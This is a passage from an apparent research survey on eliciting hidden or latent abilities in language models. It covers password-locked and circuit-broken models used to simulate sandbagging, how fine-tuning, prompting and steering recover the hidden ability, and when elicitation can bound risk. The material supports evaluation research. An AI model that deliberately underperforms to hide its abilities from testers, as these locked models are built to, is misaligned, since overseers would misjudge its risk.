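| Two training steps on the weaker model's answers | 61.4 | 23.5 |

The last method closed about 86% of the gap to the original model's 71.2%, even though most of the training answers were wrong. After the unrelated chat training, the locked and original models scored almost the same, which suggests that the training removed the lock but also damaged the ability behind it. A tester who saw only the 31.4% could easily blame the lock for the whole shortfall. It is unclear why the last treatment hurt the original model so much more than the locked one.

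Combining methods may avoid the need for strong demonstrations. Finke and colleagues report that Ryd and colleagues (2026) recovered almost all of the performance of password-locked models by fine-tuning on a weak model's worked answers and then using reinforcement learning, with the weak model judging the results.

### Circuit-breaking, a harder lock

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared fine-tuning with methods that require fewer resources, including few-shot prompting, prefilling and activation steering. In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and has the model continue. Activation steering changes the numbers a model calculates internally while it processes a prompt, without changing its weights.

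They tested these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on locked models that they had also trained with circuit-breaking. An ordinary lock trains the model to write a poor answer without the password. Circuit-breaking trains the model's internal activations to move away from the pattern that leads to a useful answer when the password is missing.

In both kinds of model, prompting methods recovered the ability to answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, but steering did not. On programming problems, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. A prompt that partly overcomes the lock helps much less with programming because a program needs a long run of correct tokens, while a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter. Hofstätter and colleagues found that combining methods helped, but they recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

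Two later experiments complicate that recommendation. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, retested both kinds of model. These are the percentages of correct answers for two versions of Mistral, a base model and one trained to follow instructions:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
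|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

Prompting beat fine-tuning by a wide margin on the password-locked models. The fine-tuning results for the locked base model also had a standard deviation of 17 points across five runs. One possible reason is a shortage of data. Some of the team's other experiments used only four or sixteen demonstrations, and Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. A tester who had only fine-tuned these models would have badly underestimated them.

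Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, got much better results from fine-tuning. On each of eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, it recovered an average of 90% to 103% of the gap between scores without and with the password. (Recovery exceeds 100% when a model does better than it did with the password.) But on their own circuit-broken model, fine-tuning recovered 19% at most. The ability was still there, since the password restored nearly the full score.

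### Why steering had failed

Le and colleagues also found a form of steering that works on password-locked models. They averaged a model's activations with and without the password, and took the difference as a direction *v*. The usual way to steer a model is to add a fixed amount of *v* to its activations *h*. Le and colleagues instead set the position along *v* to *t*, its average value with the password:

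*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t v*.

The middle term removes the current position and the last term adds the new one. In one small model, the position was about −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached roughly 31, about 61% of the way between them, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero, only 29% of the way, recovered about a third of the gap on average. A change in the right direction can therefore seem ineffective because it is too small.

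With this method, steering recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on the eleven models. It also recovered 99% and 94% on the two password-locked Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, so the earlier failure was due to the form of steering used.

The method is seriously limited as an evaluation tool because it needs a few examples of the model performing well, and Le and colleagues got most of these by using the password. Examples from school science questions could unlock dangerous biology knowledge, so the tester doesn't need to see the dangerous ability first. But a version that never used the password recovered only about 28% of the gap on a test of dangerous knowledge.

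How the tester scores the answers also matters. On a released circuit-broken model, the new steering method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at the probability of each answer letter. But the model often generated incoherent text, and the recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

### When fine-tuning puts an upper limit on risk

A high score after fine-tuning shows what a model can do, but a developer usually wants to know what it can't do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines what has to be true before a developer can treat the elicited score as an upper limit. (Redwood is an AI safety organisation where Greenblatt and Roger worked.)

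Matching testers to likely attackers covers the risk from people who work on a model. The analysis is mainly about a different risk, that the model will do better in real use than in the test. The developer therefore has to rule out hidden abilities that ordinary use might bring out. The argument that fine-tuning can do this relies on three claims:

- If something makes the model do badly on the test problems, it also makes the model do badly on the training problems.
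- Doing badly on the training problems leads to a higher error or a lower reward.
- Training removes behaviour that has this cost.

The training problems may not cover the hidden ability. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If the hidden ability matters for only one of the test tasks, training the model on the five training tasks may leave it hidden. Splitting the tasks at random solves this only when there are many similar tasks.

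Training a model to imitate people can also make it perform worse, because its own strategy may work better than theirs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. Fine-tuning an agent on recordings of those people could teach it to check less often and so do worse. The training would have worked as intended, but the resulting low score would not be an upper limit on what the agent could do.

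Greenblatt and colleagues had seen a milder form of this on the task of explaining faults in programs. The good answers used to lock that model came from a strong model trained with reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on the reference explanations never brought the locked model back to the strong model's level. Fine-tuning on the strong model's own explanations brought it very close, but a real evaluator would not have those explanations.

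Reinforcement learning doesn't require imitation, but the model has to try a good strategy sometimes, and people have to recognise that it worked. Redwood Research suggests having testers propose strategies and check that the model follows them. This is hard when there are many possible strategies and people can't guess which ones suit the model.

Even with a good signal, a few expensive demonstrations may not be enough to elicit an ability. Fine-tuning may also be unable to elicit some abilities at all. For example, a future model might learn from a month of experience held in its working memory, while developers can only train it directly on much shorter periods. Redwood sees how well elicitation works as ultimately an empirical question. It notes that models built to do badly may differ from models that do badly for natural reasons, but thinks experiments on a few models that underperform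 in different ways could greatly reduce this worry.

### Are undiscovered abilities like locked ones?

Researchers hide these abilities on purpose, and an ability that nobody has yet found might be easier or harder to recover.

Locked abilities are probably unusually easy to recover by fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behaviour into the model shortly before testing it, so it may have been easier to bring out than an ability the model picked up from a few web pages. The lock may also be a simple switch, as the sharp threshold in the steering experiment suggests. To test whether a late, shallow lock explained their results, they trained very small models on a toy task of applying simple functions to numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, though they still needed few.

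With prompting, though, deliberately hidden abilities may be harder to elicit than those nobody tried to hide. Nobody had trained GPT-3 to translate badly when its prompt lacked the right labels, so a simple change of wording was enough to elicit better translations. A password-locked model has been trained to give poor answers to ordinary prompts, and Greenblatt and colleagues trained their MMLU model to do so even after a correct example. Researchers can also make a lock much stronger. Finke and colleagues built a model that found none of the harder flaws under any of their prompting methods, and only 7.8% after the two training steps that had unlocked the ordinary model. Its hidden reasoning still identified the flaws about as often as the original model's did.

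These experiments also leave out some of the largest gains described so far. A search engine or a better scaffold can let a model do things that no prompt would, whereas a locked model can already do the task when given the password. Researchers can only measure recovery up to a level they have already seen, so the method can't reveal an ability they don't know how to bring out.

Greenblatt and colleagues accept that their results are weaker evidence about accidental failures of elicitation than about abilities someone has hidden on purpose. A closer test of accidental failures would be to fine-tune an old model such as GPT-3 using only the methods available at its release, then compare the scores with what users later got from it by prompting, but none of these experiments did this.

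## Why a success shows an ability and a failure does not show its absence

Researchers who lock a model's ability behind a password already know the ability is there, but someone testing an ordinary model has to infer it from successes and failures. Gwern and Sabeti proposed in 2020 that a success proves an ability but a failure doesn't disprove it. This rule is logically sound if "ability" means what they took it to mean, but both halves need correcting before a tester can rely on them.

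### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A model has an ability if at least one combination of prompt and decoding method gets it to succeed at the task.
2. A success shows that such a combination exists.
3. A failure shows only that the tester's own combination did not work.
4. Nobody can try every combination. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens.

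One success therefore shows that a model has an ability, but no realistic number of failures shows that it lacks one. The same is true of any claim that something exists somewhere. Finding a lost key in the house proves that it was there, but searching three rooms without finding it doesn't rule out the fourth.

Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. In MIT Technology Review, Marcus and Davis argued that getting the right answer from a model with one wording does not show that the model understands. They mocked optimists who see any hint of success and conclude that "there must be a pony in here somewhere", as in the joke about a child who is delighted by a heap of manure.

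*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, has a definition closer to theirs. It counts a capability as present if the model's average score over a range of questions *q* and prompts *p* stays well above a baseline τ,

E[score(*q*, *p*)] ≥ τ,

and if small changes in wording make little difference. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time with one of ten ordinary wordings and 10% of the time with each of the others (invented figures). By the first premise it has the ability. Its average is only 18%, so if guessing would score 10%, it barely qualifies under the second definition, and the sensitivity to wording probably disqualifies it.

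*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also defines a capability as a stable pattern, here across groups of similar test questions. It treats a single failed question as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because an unlucky sample, ambiguous wording or a mistake in extracting the answer could have caused it. The same caution should apply to a single success.

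An average is more useful for someone choosing a model for everyday work. It can badly mislead a safety tester, because an attacker who knows the wording that works 90% of the time will use only that wording. The first premise is closer to what the tester needs, but it is too generous as stated.

### What a success has to beat

A program that picks tokens at random will eventually write any given answer, so under the first premise it has every ability. On average, it would need about 10⁴⁷ tries to write a particular ten-token answer, but only two to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. Success is therefore evidence of an ability only if it occurs more often than it would without the ability, a rate called the baseline.

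Trying many prompts and keeping the best result raises the score expected from guessing alone. On a test of 20 yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If a tester tries 40 wordings and the model guesses independently with each, the chance that at least one wording reaches 15 is about 57%. The tester can fix this by running the best wording on 20 new questions, where guessing again has only about a 2% chance of reaching 15.

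Luck is a much less plausible explanation for long answers. A working program of a hundred tokens is strong evidence of ability even if it took a thousand samples to get. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a problem. Below the first, set close to zero, success is practically impossible within a given computing budget. Above the second, the model solves the problem reliably. The second threshold is meant to exclude "lucky guesses", but a success rate between the two need not reflect guessing. Codex solved one HumanEval problem in only 0.5% of its attempts, but random text would essentially never pass the tests.

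A prompt can also contain the solution. In the extreme case, the model just copies an answer the tester pasted in. Greenblatt and colleagues ruled out such cases by requiring a "reasonable" prompt, but many real prompts give away part of the solution. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, pointed out that a person who keeps improving a prompt adds more of their own knowledge of the language and the task. The tester is then measuring the person and the model together, and can't easily tell which parts of the task the model could do alone. But nost accepted that a prompt that works on every variation of a task is good evidence that the model can do it.

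One check is to run the same prompts on a much weaker model, with the same number of samples and the same method of choosing among them. If the weaker model does about as well, the success is mostly due to the prompt or the person choosing. People rarely did this in the early experiments. nost wondered what the smallest GPT-2 could have done with as much attention as GPT-3 was getting, and guessed "probably not much", but counted the missing comparison as a source of bias.

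In some cases the prompt clearly didn't supply the method. One early user had GPT-3 sort lists of five whole numbers and reported these results:

| Prompt | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Plain description of the task, no examples | 28% |
| Ten solved examples | 50% |
| Text in the style of Python documentation, no examples | 76% |

A random ordering of five different numbers is correct once in 120 tries on average, so GPT-3 did better than chance with every prompt. The best prompt contained no more information about how to sort than the worst, so the additional successes must have come from the model. A tester who tried only the plain description would have missed most of them.

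Even so, the result shows an ability to sort short lists. GPT-3 may have been drawing on the many short lists in programming tutorials, in which case it could fail completely on a list of 50 numbers. Barnett and Thiergart make a similar point about safety tests. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard set on computer security will probably answer about 60% of similar questions from the same set, but real-world problems don't come from that set. The model might do worse on them, or it might do much better because real conditions allow approaches the test did not.

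Sharing only the best outputs makes a model's typical performance look better than it is, as does sharing only the best prompts. If someone picks a good poem from 100 samples and reports how many they drew, readers learn that the model can produce such a poem about once in 100 tries. Without that number, readers can't tell how much of the quality came from the model and how much from the person choosing.

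### What repeated failures can rule out

According to Sabeti's post *GPT-3*, a failure proves only "that your prompt didn’t work". When outputs are sampled randomly, a single failure doesn't prove even that, because the same prompt might work on the next try.

If a prompt succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows what follows if a tester draws 300 samples with one prompt and sees no successes.

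| True success rate | Chance of 300 failures | Chance of at least one success in 3,000 more tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 22% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 5% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | 0.2% | nearly 100% |

After 300 failures in a row, a tester can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. For *n* failures in a row, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. But 300 failures are quite likely if the true rate is 0.1%, and 3,000 attempts would then have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The limit also applies only to the prompt and settings tested, and the success rate could be 76% with a different prompt.

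To learn about the ability itself, the tester has to vary the prompt. Suppose the tester starts out thinking it equally likely that the model has the ability and that it doesn't. If it does, each new prompt has a one-in-five chance of working, independently of the others. Ten prompts would then all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, while a model without the ability would certainly fail them all. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the ability after ten failures is

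(0.5 × 0.107) / (0.5 × 0.107 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 10%.

So failures are evidence that a model lacks an ability, even though they never prove it. In this example, ten failures lowered the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 10%.

The calculation assumes that the prompts fail independently, but a tester's prompts tend to resemble each other, so one defect can spoil them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all ten prompts share a defect that would make them fail regardless of the model's ability. A model with the ability would then fail all ten with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.107, or about 55%. After ten failures, the probability that the model has the ability falls only to about 36%.

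| Failed prompts | Ability, if prompts are independent | Ability, with an even chance of a shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% |
| 20 | 1% | 34% |
| 100 | nearly 0% | 33% |

In the last column, the probability can't fall below a third however many prompts of the same kind the tester adds. After the first ten, the tester would learn far more by looking for the defect. For example, if the model succeeds at an easier task in the same format, the format is probably not at fault. If such checks reduced the chance of a shared defect from 50% to 10%, the same ten failures would lower the probability that the model has the ability to about 16%.

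Several prompts used with GPT-3 had defects of this kind. Every sum written without commas had the same tokenization problem, and every question that required an immediate answer kept the model from writing out intermediate steps. Rewording those prompts repeatedly would not have helped.

The result also depends on the assumption that one prompt in five would work. If only one in 50 would, ten independent failures lower the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to just 45%. Nobody knows this proportion for a new model and task, so these calculations can't give a trustworthy probability, but they show that the variety of the prompts matters more than their number.

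### Training the model instead of trying more prompts

nost thought that more prompting was the wrong remedy. A base model predicts what people would write, and people are often wrong, so part of its job is to make the mistakes that a particular writer would make. A prompt therefore leaves some doubt about whether a correct answer is even the likeliest continuation. nost preferred to train the model on the task, which he or she compared to putting food at the end of a maze to find out whether a mouse can solve it. The training signal tells the model exactly which outputs count as success.

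nost's main example was the GPT-3 paper itself. On most of its tasks, GPT-3 with examples in the prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its scores suggested, or a huge increase in size had added very little. nost drafted the essay in July 2021 and wrote that nobody knew which was true and that "no amount of prompting can tell you".

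By November, nost had added a correction noting that a paper from March of that year had already described a way to tune the prompt automatically, which made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. nost knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3. The correction is a small example of the problem nost was describing, since the answer that seemed out of reach depended on an already published method.

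Prompting and training can fail to elicit an ability for different reasons, so a failure of both is better evidence that the ability is absent than a failure of either alone. It still isn't proof, because fine-tuning one circuit-broken model recovered at most 19% of an ability that researchers knew it had.

### GPT-3 and the parity task

Parity is the hardest early case to explain for people who blamed every failure on the prompt. GPT-3 did not learn to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones, no matter how many examples Gwern added.

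A question on the forum LessWrong, *how well can the gpt architecture solve the parity task*, gives seven examples, including these:

```
11 -> 0
101 -> 0
1101 -> 1
```

According to the reply, GPT-3 mostly copied the previous line. Putting spaces between the digits to make each a separate token didn't help, and the probabilities of the two answers stayed near 50:50.

When GPT-3 mislabelled film reviews, its probabilities still contained the right information, and a simple correction recovered it. On the parity task, the probabilities showed no sign that the model was counting the ones.

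The forum question also contradicts its own examples. Its text asks for a 1 when the number of ones is *even*, but in all seven examples a 1 appears when the number is *odd*. Anyone who pasted the whole question into GPT-3 would have given it contradictory instructions, and every failed attempt would have had the same flaw in its prompt.

The prompts made up only of strings and answers all had a more important defect. They required GPT-3 to answer immediately, although the natural way to find parity is one digit at a time. For 1101, a person might note "odd, even, even, odd" while reading the digits. Each step needs only the previous note and the next digit.

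The user who answered the forum question later added that parity might be possible if each example included written steps, but called this "somewhat cheating". Another user who tried it invented a notation for working through the digits in pairs and reported that GPT-3 followed the procedure almost perfectly. A third found that GPT-3 worked through the problem fairly well when told to count the ones, though it sometimes made mistakes. Explaining what parity is had not been enough.

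Whether this counts as cheating depends on which ability is being tested. The users supplied the algorithm, so their success shows that GPT-3 could mostly carry out a simple procedure, but it is little evidence of whether GPT-3 could have found one. Their success also does not contradict the earlier result. GPT-3 showed no ability to answer parity questions immediately from examples, and ten more prompts of the same kind would probably have confirmed that.

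Even a mostly reliable procedure can look like guessing here. Each slip reverses the running note, and a second slip reverses it back. If the model makes a mistake on a fraction *e* of the digits, the chance of a correct final answer on a string of *n* digits is

(1 + (1 − 2*e*)ⁿ) / 2.

A model that makes mistakes on 5% of the digits in a string of 12 gets the final answer right about 64% of the time. On a test of 20 strings, that is about 13 right answers, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 13% of the time. A tester who recorded only the final answers could easily miss the procedure, even though it would be obvious from the written steps.

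### Can anything refute the claim?

If a tester can blame every failure on the prompt, no result can count against the claim that a model has an ability. This can become frustrating. In a 2020 session of AI Dungeon, a user named Arthur Breitman tried to teach a character called John to recognise balanced parentheses, where every opening bracket has a matching closing one, but John kept getting it wrong.

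Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, suggested three explanations. GPT-3 might be unable to do the task, it might need a different prompt, or it might have worked out the right answer internally and written a wrong one because John seemed like someone who would fail. He offered OpenAI $1,000 if it could show definitively whether the third had happened, but expected nobody to claim the money.

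A forum user then spent a long time trying other characters and settings in the game. Mathematicians, a calculator that printed "BALANCED" or "UNBALANCED", and a simulated Python program all failed. The user concluded that the model was working more like autocomplete and accused Yudkowsky of an "outrageously one-sided demand for rigor", similar to asking someone to prove that God did not burn an image of the Virgin Mary into toast.

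These attempts are reasonable evidence against the third explanation, because a model that failed only because it was staying in character should have done better when playing a mathematician or a computer. They are weaker evidence about GPT-3 itself, since all of them went through AI Dungeon, which used a fine-tuned model and hidden text.

Another participant proposed a test that didn't depend on finding the right prompt by luck. The tester would write one prompt about a clever person and one about a stupid person, include the same question in both, and compare the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the correct answer. If GPT-3 was able to answer but was imitating someone who couldn't, the probability should be noticeably higher with the clever person. Repeating this with harder questions would show where the difference disappeared. Equal probabilities could refute that explanation for a failure,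 but they would not rule out an ability that neither prompt brought out.

Under the terms of his offer, Yudkowsky would not pay if OpenAI merely showed that GPT-3 still couldn't learn the task after many attempts at prompting under more flexible conditions. He agreed that this would answer the question, but in a less interesting way. So he accepted that a wide enough search could settle the matter for practical purposes.

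The charge is correct about the unlimited claim that some prompt works, which a single success can confirm but testing can't refute. A hard limit on the model can sometimes refute it. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so no single prompt could get it to summarise the whole of a long novel it had never seen. One success refutes the opposite claim, that no language model will ever do a task, but no amount of testing can confirm it. In both cases, it is a mistake to treat the claim as supported just because nobody has refuted it.

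### Absence relative to a budget

A tester can avoid the problem by making a narrower claim that states the tasks, methods, resources and success rate. For example, a developer might claim that two skilled people with two weeks, the ability to fine-tune the model and $50,000 of computing could not get it to complete more than 5% of a particular set of 40 hacking tasks. A second team can refute this by exceeding 5% within the same limits. If several capable teams try and fail, the claim is well supported but not certain.

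Anthropic's rule about improvements costing less than 1% of training and METR's standard of what another team could "rapidly and predictably" achieve are both claims of this kind. The narrower claim also avoids one of Barnett and Thiergart's main objections to safety tests, that testers have no principled way to determine whether elicitation has been as good as possible. For this claim, testers only need to know what people could achieve with the stated resources.

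Showing that a model rarely succeeds can take a lot of testing. Suppose an attacker can make 100 attempts, and a developer wants to be 95% confident that the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is below 5%. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.05%, and confirming this by sampling alone takes about 5,800 failures in a row. Few developers could run that many attempts at a task lasting hours, so they also have to look at how far the failed attempts got.

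A risk assessment for misuse only needs to show that people can't elicit a dangerous ability with realistic effort, even if the model has it. If nobody can find a prompt that draws out the ability, nobody can use it to cause harm. Barnett and Thiergart observe that evaluators of misuse need to consider only what people can elicit, which may be less than the model's full potential.

The same paper suggests a natural limit on the attacker's budget. When a model is not much better than people at a task, an attacker may find it easier to do the work directly than to spend heavily on elicitation. An attacker who could hire an expert for $100,000 has little reason to spend $1 million getting the same help from a model. The limit disappears if the model can do something people can't, or can repeat an attack cheaply on a large scale. A $1 million elicitation effort spread over 10,000 attacks costs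 $100 per attack.

Once someone posts a working prompt, others can easily copy it, as happened with many of the early discoveries about GPT-3. The developer of a widely available model should therefore consider the combined effort of everyone who might look for a prompt and share it, not only the effort of a single attacker.

A budget based on human effort is much less reassuring if the danger comes from the model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator found. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that can do most parts of a dangerous task might learn the missing part from what it reads as it works, with no change to its weights. The developer would then have to estimate what the model could achieve with the time and tools available to it, and human testers' failures would be weaker evidence about that.

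## Which of these abilities were already in the model

So far, "latent" has meant only that earlier tests missed an ability. This covers almost every case since GPT-2, including some in which much of the improvement came from a search engine or thousands of training examples. But the word ordinarily also suggests that the model already had what the task required. Whether it did depends on what the person eliciting the ability added.

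### What people supplied in each case

People stated the task, gave the model room for intermediate steps, added a way to choose among its answers, gave it access to outside information and actions, or changed its weights. Some methods combined several of these. The last column gives a judgment of how well "latent" fits in the stronger sense.

| Case | What people supplied | How well "latent" fits |
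|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 summarising after "TL;DR:" | Statement of the task | Well for recognising the task, but the summaries showed little skill |
| GPT-3 translating after plain language labels | Statement of the task | Very well, since the labels contain no French |
| GPT-3 rejecting nonsense questions | Statement of the task, with examples | Partly, since it may have been rejecting unfamiliar questions |
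| Large models following reversed labels | Statement of the task, through examples | Well for judging reviews, poorly for the reversed rule |
| GPT-3 sorting news after calibration | Better choice among possible labels | Very well, since the correction used no labelled answers |
| InstructGPT solving word problems after "Let's think step by step" | Room for steps | Well, provided the model may write before it answers |
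| GPT-3 finding parity in writing | Room for steps, and the method | Well for following the method, poorly for finding it |
| Astra keeping its reasoning between turns | Room for steps | Well, since the reasoning was its own |
| Codex solving more problems with 100 samples | Choice among answers, using tests | Well for common successes, less well for very rare ones |
| GPT-3 with a trained verifier | Choice among answers, using a second model | Well for writing solutions, poorly for recognising good ones |
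| Codex with a Python interpreter | Outside calculation | Well for setting up the problem, poorly for the arithmetic |
| PaLM answering questions with Wikipedia | Outside information and actions | Well for searching and reading, poorly for facts it had to look up |
| WebGPT | Outside information and changed weights | Uncertain, since training taught both the browser and which answers people prefer |
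| InstructGPT following plain requests | Changed weights | Fairly well, since careful prompts got similar behaviour from GPT-3 |
| Codex writing programs | Changed weights | Poorly, since it trained on 100 billion tokens of code |
| Password-locked models after a few demonstrations | Changed weights | Very well, since researchers had hidden the ability themselves |

In many rows, the word fits only part of the task. Whether the weights changed also doesn't show whether the model already had the ability. Fine-tuning on a single demonstration can unlock a programming model, but this adds less to the model's ability than a prompt that spells out how to compute parity, even though the prompt changes no weights.

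### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a person or animal knows, from performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why a native speaker might say "swimmed" or get lost in a long sentence. The speaker knows the grammar but has limited memory and attention. By contrast, someone who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin because they never learned it lacks the competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to machines, mainly to neural networks that classify images.

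Psychologists check for competence by removing an obstacle to performance. Babies who drop their toys may not understand gravity, or they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists show babies objects that rest on a surface or float without support, the babies look longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

Removing an obstacle can also make a failure stronger evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to talk, but they may have the wrong vocal tract for speech. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar of sign language, and his vocal tract could not explain that failure.

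Firestone recommends comparing people and machines under similar limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Some image networks, for example, label a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle". They have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can describe the pattern however they like. When Zhou and Firestone gave people labels from the same list, people agreed with the networks more often than they would have by chance.

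Several of GPT-3's failures look like limits on performance. It did better on long sums when the numbers had commas, though the commas added no knowledge of arithmetic. Failures that came from having to answer immediately are less clear, because some calculations may not fit into one pass through the model's layers. But Chomsky counted limited working memory as a limit on performance, and nobody doubts that people who do long multiplication on paper can multiply. By that standard, a model that can multiply only when it writes out the steps still has the competence.

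### Harding and Sharadin's analysis

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from a definition they think most researchers use: a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, including the prompt and decoding method. This is close to Gwern and Sabeti's view, but it also requires the success to be reliable.

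One objection to inferring an ability from a correct answer is that the answer can be right by coincidence. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, a model that outputs 57 has given the right sum without adding anything. A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers can also get a perfect score without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

Their own definition adds a condition. A model can do a task if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. For short, they say that the model "tries", without claiming that it has intentions. They propose a two-part test:

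- The output changes when someone changes a part of the input that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24.
- The output stays the same when someone changes a part that doesn't matter, such as replacing "+" with "plus".

An evaluator would discard the outputs that fail this test and measure how often the rest are right. This supports Reynolds and McDonell's advice to score GPT-3's translations separately from outputs that were not attempts at translation, such as rows of underscores.

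The analysis also separates methods whose effects look the same in a benchmark score. Harding and Sharadin think that examples in a prompt can get a model to attempt the right task, while chain of thought makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it attempt them less often but usually leaves the ability in place.

The test is hard to apply to a model that is sensitive to its prompt. In an invented example, a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and rewording the prompt changes 10 of its right answers and 30 of its wrong ones. If the evaluator discards all 40, the score rises from 60% to 83%, but many of the discarded wrong answers may have been real attempts at questions that were difficult for the model. Harding and Sharadin accept that researchers can't always determine from behaviour alone what an output was directed at, and may have to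 study the model's internal workings.

### A weak model that needs a search engine

Suppose a small model answers 20% of a set of history questions on its own and 70% with a search engine.

On the competence view, the model didn't know most of the extra answers. Its failures without the search engine are more like not knowing Mandarin than like saying "swimmed". The search engine does reveal a different competence, the ability to choose useful searches and find answers in the results. To compare the model fairly with people, a tester would let the people search too.

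Harding and Sharadin take a language model to be its weights and architecture, and treat the tools around it as part of the conditions. On their analysis, this model can answer the questions in conditions that include a search engine. If the surrounding system becomes complex enough, they would treat the combination as a new model. They would also count a component as part of the model if every evaluation includes it.

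The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different abilities. The ability to answer history questions with a search engine was latent if the model could already search and read well enough, but knowledge of history was not. A tester can check which the model is using by changing a date in the search results. If the model's answer changes too, it is relying on the page, although it might also know the right date and trust the page more.

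### A model that needs a hundred demonstrations

Now suppose a model fails a task under every prompt that testers try, but succeeds after fine-tuning on a hundred demonstrations.

Firestone gives a similar example. Many image networks label a cat with an elephant's skin texture "elephant", while people call it a cat. When researchers trained networks on images whose textures gave no clue to the object, the networks used shape. Firestone concludes that such networks could have used shape all along, but that their usual training had never required it. The result shows that networks of this design can learn to use shape, but it is weaker evidence that the original networks could have done so without a change to their weights.

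He contrasts this with a task where training hardly helped. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all stayed at or near chance. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a second model, so the success of fine-tuning doesn't directly show what the original could do. But if the fine-tuning needed very little computation compared with the original training, they count its success as indirect evidence that the ability was already there. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the amount of computation needed.

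The content of the demonstrations matters as well as their number. A hundred yes-or-no labels contain at most 100 bits, which is enough to teach a simple rule but far too little to teach a language. A hundred written solutions of 300 tokens each contain 30,000 tokens, which could teach a short procedure in detail.

As with prompts, testers can compare the model with a much weaker one. If the weaker model improves just as much, the demonstrations probably taught the task. Testers can also check parts of the ability that the demonstrations leave out. For example, fine-tuning the password-locked models on programming also unlocked their mathematical ability, which could not have come from the programming examples.

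### Emergent abilities depend on the test

Whether an ability was already in a model also matters for deciding when models acquired it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In practice, they looked for scores that stay near chance as models grow and then rise well above it. They listed the size at which each ability appeared:

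| Ability | Method | Weights | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | Examples in the prompt | 13 billion | GPT-3 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | Examples in the prompt | 175 billion | GPT-3 |
| Eight-digit addition | Fine-tuning with a scratchpad | 40 million | LaMDA |
| Word in Context | Examples in the prompt | 540 billion | PaLM |

How a model is prompted or trained can move these thresholds a long way. A model less than a four-thousandth the size of the full GPT-3 could do long addition after fine-tuning with a scratchpad. It learned the procedure during fine-tuning, so this doesn't show that it could already add. Word in Context is a clearer case. Wei, Tay and colleagues used it as an example of an ability that the full GPT-3 lacked and that further scaling brought out, but users got GPT-3 above 70% on the same test with a different prompt.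 The jump at 540 billion weights therefore reflects the prompt as well as the model.

Wei, Tay and colleagues thought the model size at which an ability appears could change. They found 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model, both bigger, did not. They also expected that better prompting might elicit some abilities from smaller models.

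### Is the jump in the model or in the metric?

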